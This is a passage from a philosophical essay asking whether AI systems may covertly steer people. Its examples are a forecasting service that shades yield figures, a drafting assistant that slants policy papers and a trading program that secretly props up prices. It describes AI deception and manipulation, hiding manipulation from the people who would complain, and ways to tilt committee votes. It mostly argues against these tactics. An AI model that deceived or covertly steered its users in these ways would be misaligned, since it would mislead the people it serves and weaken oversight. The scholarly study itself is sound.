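Sophie Gibert thinks this search for what is wrong with manipulation is a mistake. On what she calls the Reductive View, manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it infringes another right, specifically one against interference. In her introduction, reprinted by Soziopolis, she says autonomy matters only in the sense that people sometimes call rights against interference "autonomy rights".

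Gibert supports this with examples of manipulation that seem harmless. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters will look cheap. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is a charming family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping he will take bad shots. Each makes someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything even pro tanto wrong.

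In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply to Gibert, Parmer (2024) doubts that these tactics are as innocent as she assumes. Even if they are, he argues, manipulation could still be wrong by default (wrong unless something excuses it), because the conventions of games and other contests can supply the excuse. Gibert also mentions a negotiator who plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to make him surrender. She says nobody owes the hostage taker an apology, so he wasn't wronged. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is certainly wrong by default.

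If Gibert is correct, we need to know which right the service infringes. Her answer to a similar case suggests it is the right not to be misled. In that case, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and he thinks it will be very hard to find a theory that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

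That is a fair complaint about Tom, but the farmers' case doesn't need a general theory. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists several grounds that philosophers have given for objecting to secrecy: it can breach a duty to take care not to cause false beliefs, break an implicit promise to be truthful, or betray trust. All three apply to a forecaster, because farmers use the service to get its best estimate. Patricia Greenspan's view also applies. She thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms are different for an adviser than for, say, a rival at cards.

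So Gibert can condemn the shaded forecasts without deciding whether they are manipulation. The ministry papers also violate the right not to be misled, because their slant misleads officials even though, like Molly's remark, they contain nothing false. Unless the market's rules require disclosure, the trading program's quiet smoothing may not infringe any right, because traders don't normally have to tell each other who is buying or why. Anyone who still finds the program troubling has some reason to doubt that Gibert's view is complete.

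Cohen also argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He thinks it isn't even pro tanto bad, because it is essential to a good human life. People constantly use it as a "social lubricant", to cooperate, to get past psychological barriers and to understand each other where argument would fail or make things worse. A host who steers the conversation to a shy guest's favourite subject, without saying why, would be an example.

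The usual reply to Cohen is that he stretches the word "manipulation" to cover a great deal of ordinary tact. Even if he is right, that wouldn't help the forecasting service, because his first argument depends on manipulation being possible without deception, and the shaded forecast is deceptive. A person can accept everything Cohen says about the host and still object to the forecast because the figure is false. His view gives more support to an assistant that words its advice kindly so that an anxious user will listen.

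### Control over one's own good

None of these arguments gives special weight to the fact that the service in version A acts for the farmer's own benefit. Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that acting for someone's benefit can itself be part of the wrong. In *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)*, Parry (2026) compares a person's good to her body and her property. You may not borrow my bicycle without asking, even if you return it in better condition. Similarly, according to LSE's summary, those of us who are competent have a right to control how others may use our good, and anyone who tries to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will" trespasses on it.

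Using someone's good, in this sense, roughly means treating a benefit to her as a reason that permits what you do. In a 2024 talk on the same thesis, Parry said that when we reject an intervention that would benefit us, others may not justify it by pointing to those benefits. This would change the consequentialist's calculation. Suppose $900 of the $1,000 gained from each switch goes to the farmer and $100 to other people. If the farmers' own gains can't count in favour of deceiving them, only $300,000 of the $3 million that secrecy added each season counts. Secrecy is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 1.5 percent a season, instead of 15 percent.

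Nobody told the farmers about the shading, so they haven't rejected it. The 2026 wording covers their case more easily, since the service has not consulted them. But that wording may be too broad. A stranger who secretly pays off your debt also benefits you without consulting you, and most people would be grateful. Much depends on what counts as adequate consultation, and on whether the benefactor did something that needed an excuse, as giving a false forecast does and paying a debt usually doesn't.

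Van Oosterum's *Paternalism and Exclusion* groups Parry's earlier work with views on which something about a person's situation excludes her good as a reason for acting. David Enoch and Daniel Groll say her good shouldn't be your motive, while Parry says it can't be your justification. Van Oosterum rejects both kinds of view, but the difference between them is useful for AI. We may not be able to tell what a forecasting system's motive is, or whether it has one, but we can always ask what its operators would cite to justify the shading. In version B they would cite the neighbours' water, so Parry's argument wouldn't apply.

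### Unavoidable influence

Defenders of steering may feel that all this asks for something nobody has ever had, a decision free of outside influence. In the case of nudges, they reason roughly like this:

1. Any way of presenting a choice will push people in some direction.
2. If some push is unavoidable, choosing it on purpose is no worse than leaving it to chance.
3. So it is permissible to choose the push that does the most good.

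Jones, who shoved his rival off the crowded subway car, is a counterexample to the second premise. That shove might be wrong only because it harms the rival, so suppose instead that Jones sees a stranger about to miss her stop and bumps her onto the platform without a word. She may be glad he did, but she could reasonably ask why he didn't just tell her. She can't complain about being touched, because the car was crowded, but the crowding has no bearing on whether he should have spoken.

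Part of the nudge argument still holds despite this. A cafeteria manager who knows that people take what is at eye level can't unlearn it, and nobody should blame her merely because her arrangement affects what they take. Arranging the food at random would also be a choice, and possibly a worse one. The argument is strongest where there is no neutral option. Some policy has to come first in a list, for example, though the drafting assistant could order the list by cost or tell the officials why it chose that order.

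A forecast is different because it has a neutral option. The service has to publish some number, but publishing its best estimate isn't steering. Habit, advertising and last year's prices will still influence the farmer's decision, but they don't make 7.8 as good an answer to his question as 8.0, which is the service's best estimate.

Susan Calvin applies the argument to all of humanity at the end of "The Evitable Conflict". When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one, because climate, economic forces and war had always decided what became of people, who didn't understand them. In her view, people still don't control their future, but the Machines understand these forces and manage them for humanity's good.

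She is right that the fair comparison is with the control people really had, and any good objection to the Machines has to address it. A farmer who faced ruin in every drought had limited control over his life, and if the Machines end famine, they may give him more.

But being steered by the Machines differs from being subject to the weather. People can learn how a drought works and prepare for it by digging wells or storing grain, and their preparations don't change the drought. The Machines, by Calvin's own account, adjust their answers to allow for disobedience. Unlike a drought, they could also explain themselves, but they choose not to. Calvin's argument may justify having the Machines manage the economy, but it gives no reason for them to hide what they are doing, because humanity's ignorance of the old forces was a misfortune that the Machines could cure.

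### What the SHAPE list adds

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues sorted common objections to influence under five headings: secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity. They consider influence acceptable unless some feature makes it wrong, and they don't claim their list is complete. They also don't think secrecy is always wrong, and mention a therapy robot that might help stroke patients recover by hiding their actual progress from them.

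Privacy is the most obvious thing missing from the arguments so far. Suppose the service finds from the farmers' records that those in debt react most strongly to low forecasts, and lowers their forecasts more than other farmers'. The farmers handed over those records to get better forecasts, so the service has broken an understanding about what the records were for. That complaint would apply even if the service used the records only to send each farmer a true warning on the day he was most likely to give in.

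Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use "exogeneity" to mean that influence serves outside interests instead of those of the person influenced, or gives one group power over another. Version B is designed to serve outside interests. Version A isn't, but it still gives whoever sets the forecasts partial control over 10,000 farmers' decisions. That control matters more for markets and institutions than for any one farmer.

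The harms on the list include testimonial injustice, which happens when others wrongly discredit someone as a source of knowledge. If a farmer correctly tells his bank that his land yields 8.0 tonnes but the bank believes the service's figure of 7.8, the service has made him look like a poor judge of his own fields.

Some philosophers think people aren't responsible for what they do under an influence they can't resist (see the entry on irresistible influence). The farmer could have ignored the forecast, but he had no way of knowing there was anything to resist. Suppose a late frost kills the new crop one spring, although switching was a good bet and most farmers still come out ahead over the years. He will blame himself for a decision that was partly the service's, and his family may blame him too. As long as the shading stays secret, he can't ask the service to share the blame or the loss.

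## Could an AI know which outcomes are better?

The consequentialist case for covert steering assumes that the steered outcome is better. To judge this correctly, the AI must be right about the facts, about what people value and about how its own influence will change what they do. Secrecy makes it harder for anyone to discover that the AI is wrong.

### Who knows more about a farmer's life

Sunstein's welfarist objection to manipulation, which we set aside earlier by assuming that the steering helps, depends on his view that outsiders will probably lack critical information that the people affected have. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he traces this idea to *On Liberty*, where Mill held that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

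This applies better to version A of the farm case, where switching crops is supposed to benefit the farmer, than to version B, where it saves water for others. A farmer knows his own debts and plans, but he has no special knowledge of how much water his neighbours will need.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued more broadly in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge needed to run an economy never exists in one place. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a ship has room for more cargo. Prices let people use this knowledge without anybody collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never learn why.

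Hayek's argument is weaker where there is no price. If pumping is free, farmers can't tell from the market how fast the aquifer is emptying. A service with a good model of the aquifer could then have information that no farmer has and that prices don't reflect.

### What more data could supply

An AI might also collect much of the knowledge that Mill and Hayek thought outsiders lacked. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a corporation that gives everyone an electronic companion connected to a central server. The server learns from people's conversations with their companions how they influence each other, and predicts which ideas will spread. Hibbard's own proposed AI would learn enough about each person to predict how they would value any conceivable outcome.

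Hayek thought local knowledge couldn't be put into statistics, but machines can now record a great deal that nobody used to write down. A farming service could measure the soil in every field, track the water level and compare the incomes of similar farms before and after they switched. It might well know more than any farmer about those things. It would have more trouble with facts that exist only in a farmer's head, such as a half-formed plan to retire in two years. He might mention the plan if he knew why it mattered, but a service that is hiding its purpose can't tell him.

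Values are even harder to determine. Data can show what a farmer has chosen and what he says he wants, but these may conflict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes several layers of preference, from momentary wants and practical goals to a person's identity and most general values. It also reviews evidence that people state different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. More data about the farmer may therefore confirm that he wants to earn more and to farm as his parents did, without showing which should take priority. Data alone also cannot determine how much of a farmer's income is worth giving up for his neighbours' water.

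Hibbard calls his design extremely intrusive because of all the information it would collect, and he considers letting people opt out. But those who opted out completely would have no direct influence on what the system did, so it would judge which outcome was best without counting their values.

Even if the service knows more than farmers do, that is first a reason to tell them what it knows. Secrecy leads to better outcomes than honesty only if farmers would respond badly to the truth. In the earlier figures, shading raises the number of farms that switch from 3,000 to 6,000. The extra 3,000 farmers would have kept the old crop after an honest explanation. Some may have misunderstood it or acted out of habit, but others may have had good reasons. If 2,000 of them gain $1,000 each by switching and the other 1,000 lose $2,000 each, the gains and losses cancel out and secrecy brings no net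 benefit.

### How strongly nudges work

A steerer also needs to know what its influence will do. Researchers have studied nudges far more than shaded forecasts, and they still disagree about how well nudges work. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If people's outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size puts the average nudged person ahead of about two-thirds of people who weren't nudged.

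Such averages can be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this bias and got an average of 0.04. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disputed Mertens and colleagues' reading of the data.

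Neither correction shows that nudges never work. Maier and colleagues found signs of real variation in almost every kind of nudge they examined, so some may work well. They explained in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that their overall result was undecided, not evidence against nudging.

Replication Index's reanalysis, *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), questions the near-zero average. Of the reported effects, 91 percent are positive. The correction models assume that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, which would mean that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But the same data would appear if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Using its own method, the blog predicts that about 72 percent of the statistically significant positive results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly.

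Government trials avoid much of this dispute. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the full records of two organisations that test nudges for governments, covering 126 trials and 23 million people. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, the average nudge in these trials raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object in *Meaningless Means #2* that averages like the 8.7 figure combine results that can't sensibly be compared.

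In *Signal vs. Noise*, a personal blog post, Stehlík (2025) describes a newer review of 14 meta-analyses covering about 30 million people. The review found no reliable way to identify the settings in which nudges work, and their average effect was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

An AI might do better by learning which nudge works on which person, but a nudge can also affect people it isn't meant to help. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) cites research on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels are meant to help people who struggle with self-control, but they have only a small effect on them. They have a larger effect on people who don't struggle with self-control and who dislike the labels.

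None of this shows that shaded forecasts would fail. A nudge changes how options are presented, but a false yield figure gives the farmer a new reason to switch, and he may respond to it as strongly as he would to a true one. Experiments on AI persuasion are closer to the farmer's case.

### Mistakes that nobody can report

Suppose the service openly advises farmers to switch and says they will earn more. If their incomes fall, they can compare accounts with their neighbours and tell the service it was wrong. A farmer who switched because of a forecast the service had skewed doesn't know that anyone was steering him, so if his income falls, he will probably blame the weather.

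His reaction can also mislead the service. Suppose switching leaves him $40 a hectare worse off. At $300 a tonne, the shading makes the old crop look $60 a hectare worse than it is, so he believes he is $20 better off. He will plant the new crop again and, if the service asks, say he is satisfied. Both responses look like evidence that the steering helped him, but the service caused them by giving him a false figure.

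We can extend the earlier figures to five seasons to see how much this matters, ignoring the cost of discovery. If the service is right, each farm that switches gains $1,000 a season. Over five seasons, farms gain a total of $15 million with open advice and $30 million with shading, so secrecy adds $15 million.

If the service is wrong, each farm that switches loses $1,000 a season instead. With open advice, farmers report the mistake after one season, when 3,000 farms have lost a total of $3 million. With shading, the mistake continues for all five seasons and 6,000 farms lose a total of $30 million, which is $27 million more than with open advice.

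If *e* is the chance that the service is wrong, secrecy produces a net gain on average when $15 million × (1 − *e*) is greater than $27 million × *e*. This is true when *e* is below 15/42, or about 36 percent.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the service finds its own mistakes. The table changes only that assumption.

| Seasons before the service corrects a covert mistake | Extra loss from secrecy if the service is wrong | Chance of error above which secrecy stops paying |
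|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | 83% |
| 2 | $9 million | 63% |
| 3 | $15 million | 50% |
| 5 | $27 million | 36% |

A defender of steering could therefore reply that the service should check its own work. It could send honest forecasts to some farms, chosen at random, and compare their actual incomes with those of the other farms. This would help with mistakes about income, which might then last only a season or two, but it works less well for mistakes about values. If the service has assumed that farmers care only about income, comparing incomes won't reveal that many of them hated giving up the old crop.

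A steerer also needs to be much surer that it is right if its influence is weak. Suppose shading adds 1.4 percentage points, like the average nudge in the government trials, so that 3,140 farms switch instead of 3,000. If the service is right, secrecy adds $0.7 million over five seasons. If it is wrong and the mistake lasts all five, secrecy costs an extra $12.7 million, because the delay also harms the 3,000 farms that would have switched on open advice. On average, secrecy then loses money once the chance of error exceeds about 5 percent.

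### Koralus on learning from many separate decisions

Koralus thinks AI nudging on a large scale could prevent a whole society from correcting its mistakes. His argument starts from what he calls decentralised adaptive learning, in which many people try different things and adjust to the results. Markets and science both work this way, and no central authority sets most prices or decides what scientists believe. He thinks this ability to adapt is worth more than any good result it has produced so far, because the world keeps changing.

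Every nudge depends on some model of what each choice will lead to. If people make most of their decisions through an AI that nudges them, they will rarely consider the options it steers them away from, so they will have fewer chances to discover that its model is out of date. Koralus adds that people partly discover their values by making decisions, so the AI could also narrow the standards they use to judge it.

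His example is pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many employers promised a pension based on final salary, and employees could sensibly accept it without much thought. When employers and governments changed the system, people had to plan for themselves with little practice. Automatic enrolment helps them now, but it may leave them equally unprepared for the next change. If it also directs a large share of savings into index funds, it could help cause that change.

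Sunstein has suggested that AI could improve nudges by fitting them to each person. Koralus replies that this would make nudges harder to hold to account. People can argue about a warning label that everyone sees, but they have no shared experience to discuss if each person receives a different nudge. He thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

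Much of this argument also applies to open steering. If all 10,000 farmers trusted one honest adviser completely, they would stop trying things the adviser's model ruled out. And in the farm case, 4,000 farms still grow the old crop despite the shading, so there is plenty of evidence about how it performs. Secrecy makes that evidence harder to use, because farmers who beat the forecast will probably think they had a lucky year.

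Koralus still sees a role for AI advice because he expects people to face more decisions than they can handle alone. He wants systems that ask useful questions and help users think a problem through, instead of leading them to an answer that someone else has chosen.

### When steering changes what people want

An AI can be wrong about which outcomes make people better off, and its steering can also change the standard by which they judge those outcomes. For example, years of low forecasts from an AI service might put a farmer off his parents' crop. If the service then asks whether he is glad he switched, his answer may reflect preferences that the service helped to create.

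Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They give a person a separate reward function for each state of mind she could be in, rather than one fixed set of preferences. A reward function scores everything the AI might do. An AI's actions can move her from one state of mind to another, so the same action may score well or badly depending on which state's reward function is used.

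In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, five conspiracy theories total −100 + 400 = 300, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. By Bob's original preferences, the same five total −500. An AI that maximises the total of the scores he gives at the time will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

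Making the AI plan less far ahead removes the incentive in Bob's case, but it isn't a complete solution. Clickbait can be rewarded in a single step, and a system with a short horizon ignores the trust it later loses.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences should count. Every one of them can either encourage influence that people would object to or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Five of them show the range of problems:

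| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | The AI can ignore her earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | The AI may stop her from changing her mind |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them |
| All those she could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

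An AI that uses the preferences someone starts with might still change them, although this seems the safest choice because the AI gains nothing by changing them just to make them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds he hates the life, but by his original preferences the AI should keep him in it.

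These toy examples show what can happen, but not how often it does. They matter here because Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows exactly what the person would prefer in every state of mind, and the question of which preferences should count still remains. Pointing out that an AI has more data therefore doesn't answer that question.

Carroll and colleagues also note that Bob's scores could follow the same pattern if he were a student who disliked mathematics until his lessons taught him to enjoy it. Most people would approve of that change, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell education from manipulation. One difference is that a student usually knows that someone is trying to teach him and can ask why or object to the methods, which the farmer can't do while the shading stays secret.

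In later work, Kanwal and Tran argue that the aim should be to govern how an AI influences people's preferences over time, instead of satisfying their current preferences. Among other things, people should endorse the resulting changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good evidence. A change produced by false forecasts fails the second test, even if the farmer is pleased with it. The first test is less reliable on its own, because influence can also produce the endorsement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations, whose values change across generations and when circumstances change suddenly.

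Counting people's dislike of manipulation among the values an AI serves may not stop it from manipulating them covertly. Hibbard's design would count that dislike, since it aims to satisfy human values as a whole, but he remarks that if people assign a low value to overt manipulation, "the manipulation would be subtle". He accepts this because he thinks powerful AI will probably be manipulative anyway, and that a system based on human values is the best version available.

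His remark shows a problem with learning from complaints. If an AI loses points only when people notice that it has manipulated them, it can avoid the loss by stopping or by hiding the manipulation better. If hidden manipulation gets better results on everything else the AI measures, training will favour hiding it, unless someone other than the targets can detect it.

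## What changes when many small steps steer markets and institutions?

After ten seasons of shaded forecasts, about 5,990 of the 10,000 farms still grow the thirsty crop, compared with about 6,650 if the forecasts had been honest. Suppose the region has only one mill for that crop. Its lease runs out after ten seasons, and the owner will renew it only if at least 6,200 farms are left to supply it. The mill would stay open under honest forecasts, but under shaded ones it closes and the remaining growers lose their only buyer. The shading may hurt these farmers more than anyone else, even though it never persuaded them to switch crops.

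The service could say that no single step was serious. Each forecast was off by 0.2 tonnes, and most farmers would have planted the same crop anyway.

### Parfit's torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turned the switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. The victim couldn't feel the difference that any one turn made, but after a thousand turns he was in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and thinks they act just as wrongly as they used to.

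Parfit argues that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of a particular act when judging whether its effects make it wrong. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other, but both people act wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

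Philosophers dispute this. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Jackson denies that consequentialists must avoid the assumption Parfit attacks. Eggleston sides with Parfit, but thinks Parfit's view implies that merely taking part in something can matter morally, which doesn't fit with his other arguments. The paper defends Parfit and argues that he need not accept that implication.

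The dispute matters much less when one agent takes every step. A service that shades all the forecasts is like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned every switch himself. We can judge either one by adding up what it did, without any theory about groups. A company might try to divide the work among 10,000 copies of a model, each advising one farm. Each copy would then have raised just one farmer's chance of switching by one percentage point, but the company would still know the total.

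Small harms don't always add up to something grave. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, describes a thousand people, the Inflictors, who each give a barely noticeable shock to a thousand victims. No two share a victim, so a million people each feel one tiny pain. McMahan thinks this is wrong but much less serious than what the Harmless Torturers do, because nobody suffers agony. Steering that costs each of 10,000 farmers a dollar resembles the Inflictors' case, but steering that closes the mill is closer to the torturers', because the small effects combine to destroy something thousands of people depend on. Small influences on a market or a committee often combine in this way, since they all affect the same price or the same vote.

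The service might also point out that four out of five of the farmers who left in the first season would have left anyway. Parfit considers a similar excuse. His Single Torturer presses the button alone, knowing that his victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes and won't notice the addition. In the first printing, Parfit was inclined to think this man acts wrongly, but he preferred an argument that didn't depend on that judgment. McMahan reports that Parfit was firmer in a later printing, where he asked how it could matter whether the man produces bad effects with other people "or with Nature". McMahan agrees that it can't matter. In his view, knowingly adding to a very great harm is what counts, whatever else is causing it.

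Parfit's reasoning can also support steering. He imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice, but everyone ought to pour. In version B, where the shading saves water for other people, a defender could compare each shaded forecast to one of those pints. So adding up the steps shows how much the service has done, but not whether it did good or harm. The total also shows how much power the service has, which may be a problem even if it uses that power well.

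### How a small slant can decide a vote

The ministry case shows how large that power can be. Suppose the assistant's papers go to a committee that decides by majority vote. With neutral papers, each member is 50 percent likely to favour a certain rule, and the members decide independently. Slanted papers raise each member's chance to 55 percent. For a committee with an odd number of members *n*, each with a chance *p* of voting yes, the chance of a majority is

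P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2.

Here *k* is the number of yes votes, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*.

| Members | Extra yes votes from the slant, on average | Chance of a majority with neutral papers | Chance of a majority with slanted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 50% | 55% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 50% | 62% |
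| 101 | 5 | 50% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 50 | 50% | 99.9% |

The slant changes results more often in a large body because chance variation is smaller relative to the number of members. With 101 members, the number of yes votes typically varies by about five in either direction, and the slant adds five, which is enough to change many results. With nine members, the number varies by one or two, and the slant adds less than half a vote.

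There is a 95% chance that the slant made no difference to any given member's vote, but it raises the 101-member body's chance of adopting the rule by 34 percentage points. The people who live under the rule therefore have a stronger complaint than each member's small loss of control would suggest.

The slant could also be hard to detect from the results. A nine-member committee that votes on 20 such rules a year would adopt ten on average with neutral papers and about twelve with slanted ones, and a year with twelve would not look suspicious.

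These figures assume that the body is evenly divided and that its members decide independently. If the slant instead raises each member's chance of voting for the rule from 40 to 45 percent, the chance that a body of 101 adopts it goes from about 2 percent to about 16 percent. If each member's chance rises from 30 to 35 percent, the rule will almost certainly fail with or without the slant. If the 101 members of an evenly divided body voted in three roughly equal blocs, and the slant moved each bloc as it would move one person, the chance of a majority would rise only to about 57 percent. Real committees probably fall between independent voting and bloc voting, because members discuss the papers with each other.

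### Steering through the situation

A steerer can also leave people's judgement alone and change the circumstances in which they use it. Rudinow's malingerer did this to the psychiatrist, who saw through his act but had to admit him under the hospital's rules. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of manipulation "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind tactics such as gerrymandering, where politicians redraw voting districts to their advantage, and poison pill amendments, which make a bill unacceptable to people who would otherwise support it.

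The drafting assistant could do something similar by suggesting the order of votes. Suppose three officials must choose between rules A, B and C:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

If they vote on A and B first, A wins by two votes to one. They then compare A with C, and C wins by two to one. But if they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever rule they leave until last wins. An assistant can therefore get C adopted just by suggesting that they start with A and B. It would determine the result even though every official understands the rules and votes sincerely.

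Some philosophers wouldn't call this manipulation. Claudia Mills reserves the word for certain ways of altering what goes on in a person's mind. According to the encyclopedia, these are hard to separate from ways of changing a person's situation. Someone who threatens to end a friendship changes his friend's real options, while Iago only drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello. Yet the threat seems to interfere with the friend's mind at least as directly as the handkerchief interferes with Othello's. For the committee, it may matter more that officials can see the order of votes and object if they understand the trick, whereas they could more easily miss a slant in the wording.

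The grain program affects both situations and minds. Suppose news of a huge harvest abroad would have cut the price of grain from $200 a tonne to $180. The program instead holds it at $195 through the planting season by placing thousands of small buy orders, each moving the price by a cent or less.

A grower who has to sell that week gets $15 more per tonne, and nobody has fooled her about that. Like the psychiatrist, she faces different circumstances. Her neighbour, who is deciding what to plant, takes $195 to mean that traders expect only slightly more grain than usual, so he plants more than he would have at $180. He is more like the police officer whom the malingerer fooled, although no one has told him anything false. If the program then stops buying and the price falls, he is left with grain that he wouldn't have planted if he had seen the real price.

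### What market-abuse law forbids

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), covers misleading trades as well as false statements about markets. It mainly concerns financial instruments such as shares and futures, but its rules on manipulation also apply to trades in physical commodities that are likely or intended to affect the price of a financial instrument. A program large enough to steady the grain price would probably affect grain futures too.

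Article 12, in the text consolidated in December 2024, defines manipulation to include any trade, order or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at "an abnormal or artificial level". This part doesn't require the trader to say anything false or to intend to mislead. The article mentions algorithmic trading as one way to place manipulative orders.

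A good motive isn't a sufficient defence. The trader must prove that he had legitimate reasons and also that he followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that the regulator has approved for that market. In deciding whether to approve a practice, the regulator considers, among other things:

- whether it is substantially transparent to the market;
- whether it protects the interplay of supply and demand;
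- whether other traders can react to it properly and in time.

Secret smoothing does badly on all three. Growers can't react properly to a program they don't know about. People can't use even this defence if they affect prices through a "fictitious device" or other deception, or spread information they know or should know is misleading.

The ban on misleading information might also apply to the farm service. By lowering its yield estimates for thousands of farms, the service implies a smaller total harvest. If the crop has a futures market and traders learn of these estimates, the service could be giving a false signal about supply, however much water it saves.

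But the European Union allows some deliberate influence on prices. Banks that handle a large sale of new securities may support the price for a limited time if they disclose this, stay within price limits and report the details to the regulator. The regulation also exempts member states trading as part of their monetary or exchange-rate policy, and public bodies carrying out the Union's Common Agricultural Policy. A public agency could therefore be allowed to make the same grain purchases that would be illegal for a private program.

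Public bodies can use their exemptions without announcing their trades to the market, so the regulation doesn't forbid secrecy in every case. A private program that secretly smooths prices has neither disclosure nor a public mandate to justify it.

### The benevolent master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives one reason a mandate might matter even if the result is the same. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose kind master never gives him an order. The slave does as he likes every day, but only because his master lets him. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. Pettit calls having this power over someone domination, even if it is never used.

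By this standard, the service may dominate farmers even in a year when all its forecasts are honest, because it could shade a forecast whenever it thought best and the farmers couldn't stop it. Pettit thinks a state can restrict people without dominating them if they have enough control over what it does. A published limit on pumping might therefore leave farmers with fewer options than shaded forecasts would, but subject them to less domination, because they could challenge the limit in court or vote out the government that imposed it.

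The comparison with slavery isn't exact, because a farmer can switch to another forecaster. That option limits the service's power over him, but he will switch only if he has a reason to be dissatisfied, and secrecy keeps him from learning the best one, that the service is steering him. Pettit's account may also seem too broad, because any newspaper or seed dealer could mislead its customers. A defender can answer that domination comes in degrees. Customers can compare a newspaper with its rivals and sue a dishonest dealer, but neither remedy helps much against influence that nobody can detect.

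Democratic critics also object that nobody authorised the assistant in the ministry case to pursue its aim. Officials answer to a minister, who answers to parliament and the voters. These arrangements appear to be working normally even if slanted papers raise the chance of a rule from 50 to 84 percent, because officials still sign the decision and the minister still defends it. Opponents can't challenge an influence they don't know about, so they can argue only against the published reasons. If voters remove the minister, the assistant will go on drafting papers for her successor.

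Koralus worries about AI systems that would design their own nudges, using a model of the world and values that both update automatically. He thinks this could mean a dramatic surrender of sovereignty and threaten democratic accountability even more than centrally planned nudges do. One question about collective consent is whether the public could authorise hidden steering in advance.

### Markets and bureaucracies already steer people

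A defender of the assistant could reply that markets and bureaucracies have always steered people without their permission. People don't vote on the price of bread, and civil servants favoured some options over others long before AI. Susan Calvin defends Asimov's Machines in much the same way.

This is a broader form of the argument that some influence is unavoidable. In making that argument, Sunstein counts even a gust of wind or a romantic moon as choice architecture, his term for the way a choice is presented. Koralus replies that we could also call the unplanned streets of an old city "urban planning" or the Amazon rainforest "garden architecture", but would gain nothing by it. He adds that a government has to distinguish between doing something and failing to prevent it. A liberal government must let people do many things it may not do itself. For example, it should let a church try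 to convert people but shouldn't try to convert them itself.

This answer works well for the price of bread, because most price changes come from many people pursuing different aims, without any one of them choosing what the others will do. It works less well for companies that advertise and lobby, or for an official who lists his favourite option between two bad ones, because they steer people on purpose and often in secret. So the defender is right that the assistant isn't doing something entirely new. But when people catch an official slanting papers, they usually treat it as an abuse. The minister can question him, an inquiry can read his files, and his employer can dismiss him. The fact that officials already do this doesn't excuse the assistant, just as the crowded subway car didn't excuse Jones.

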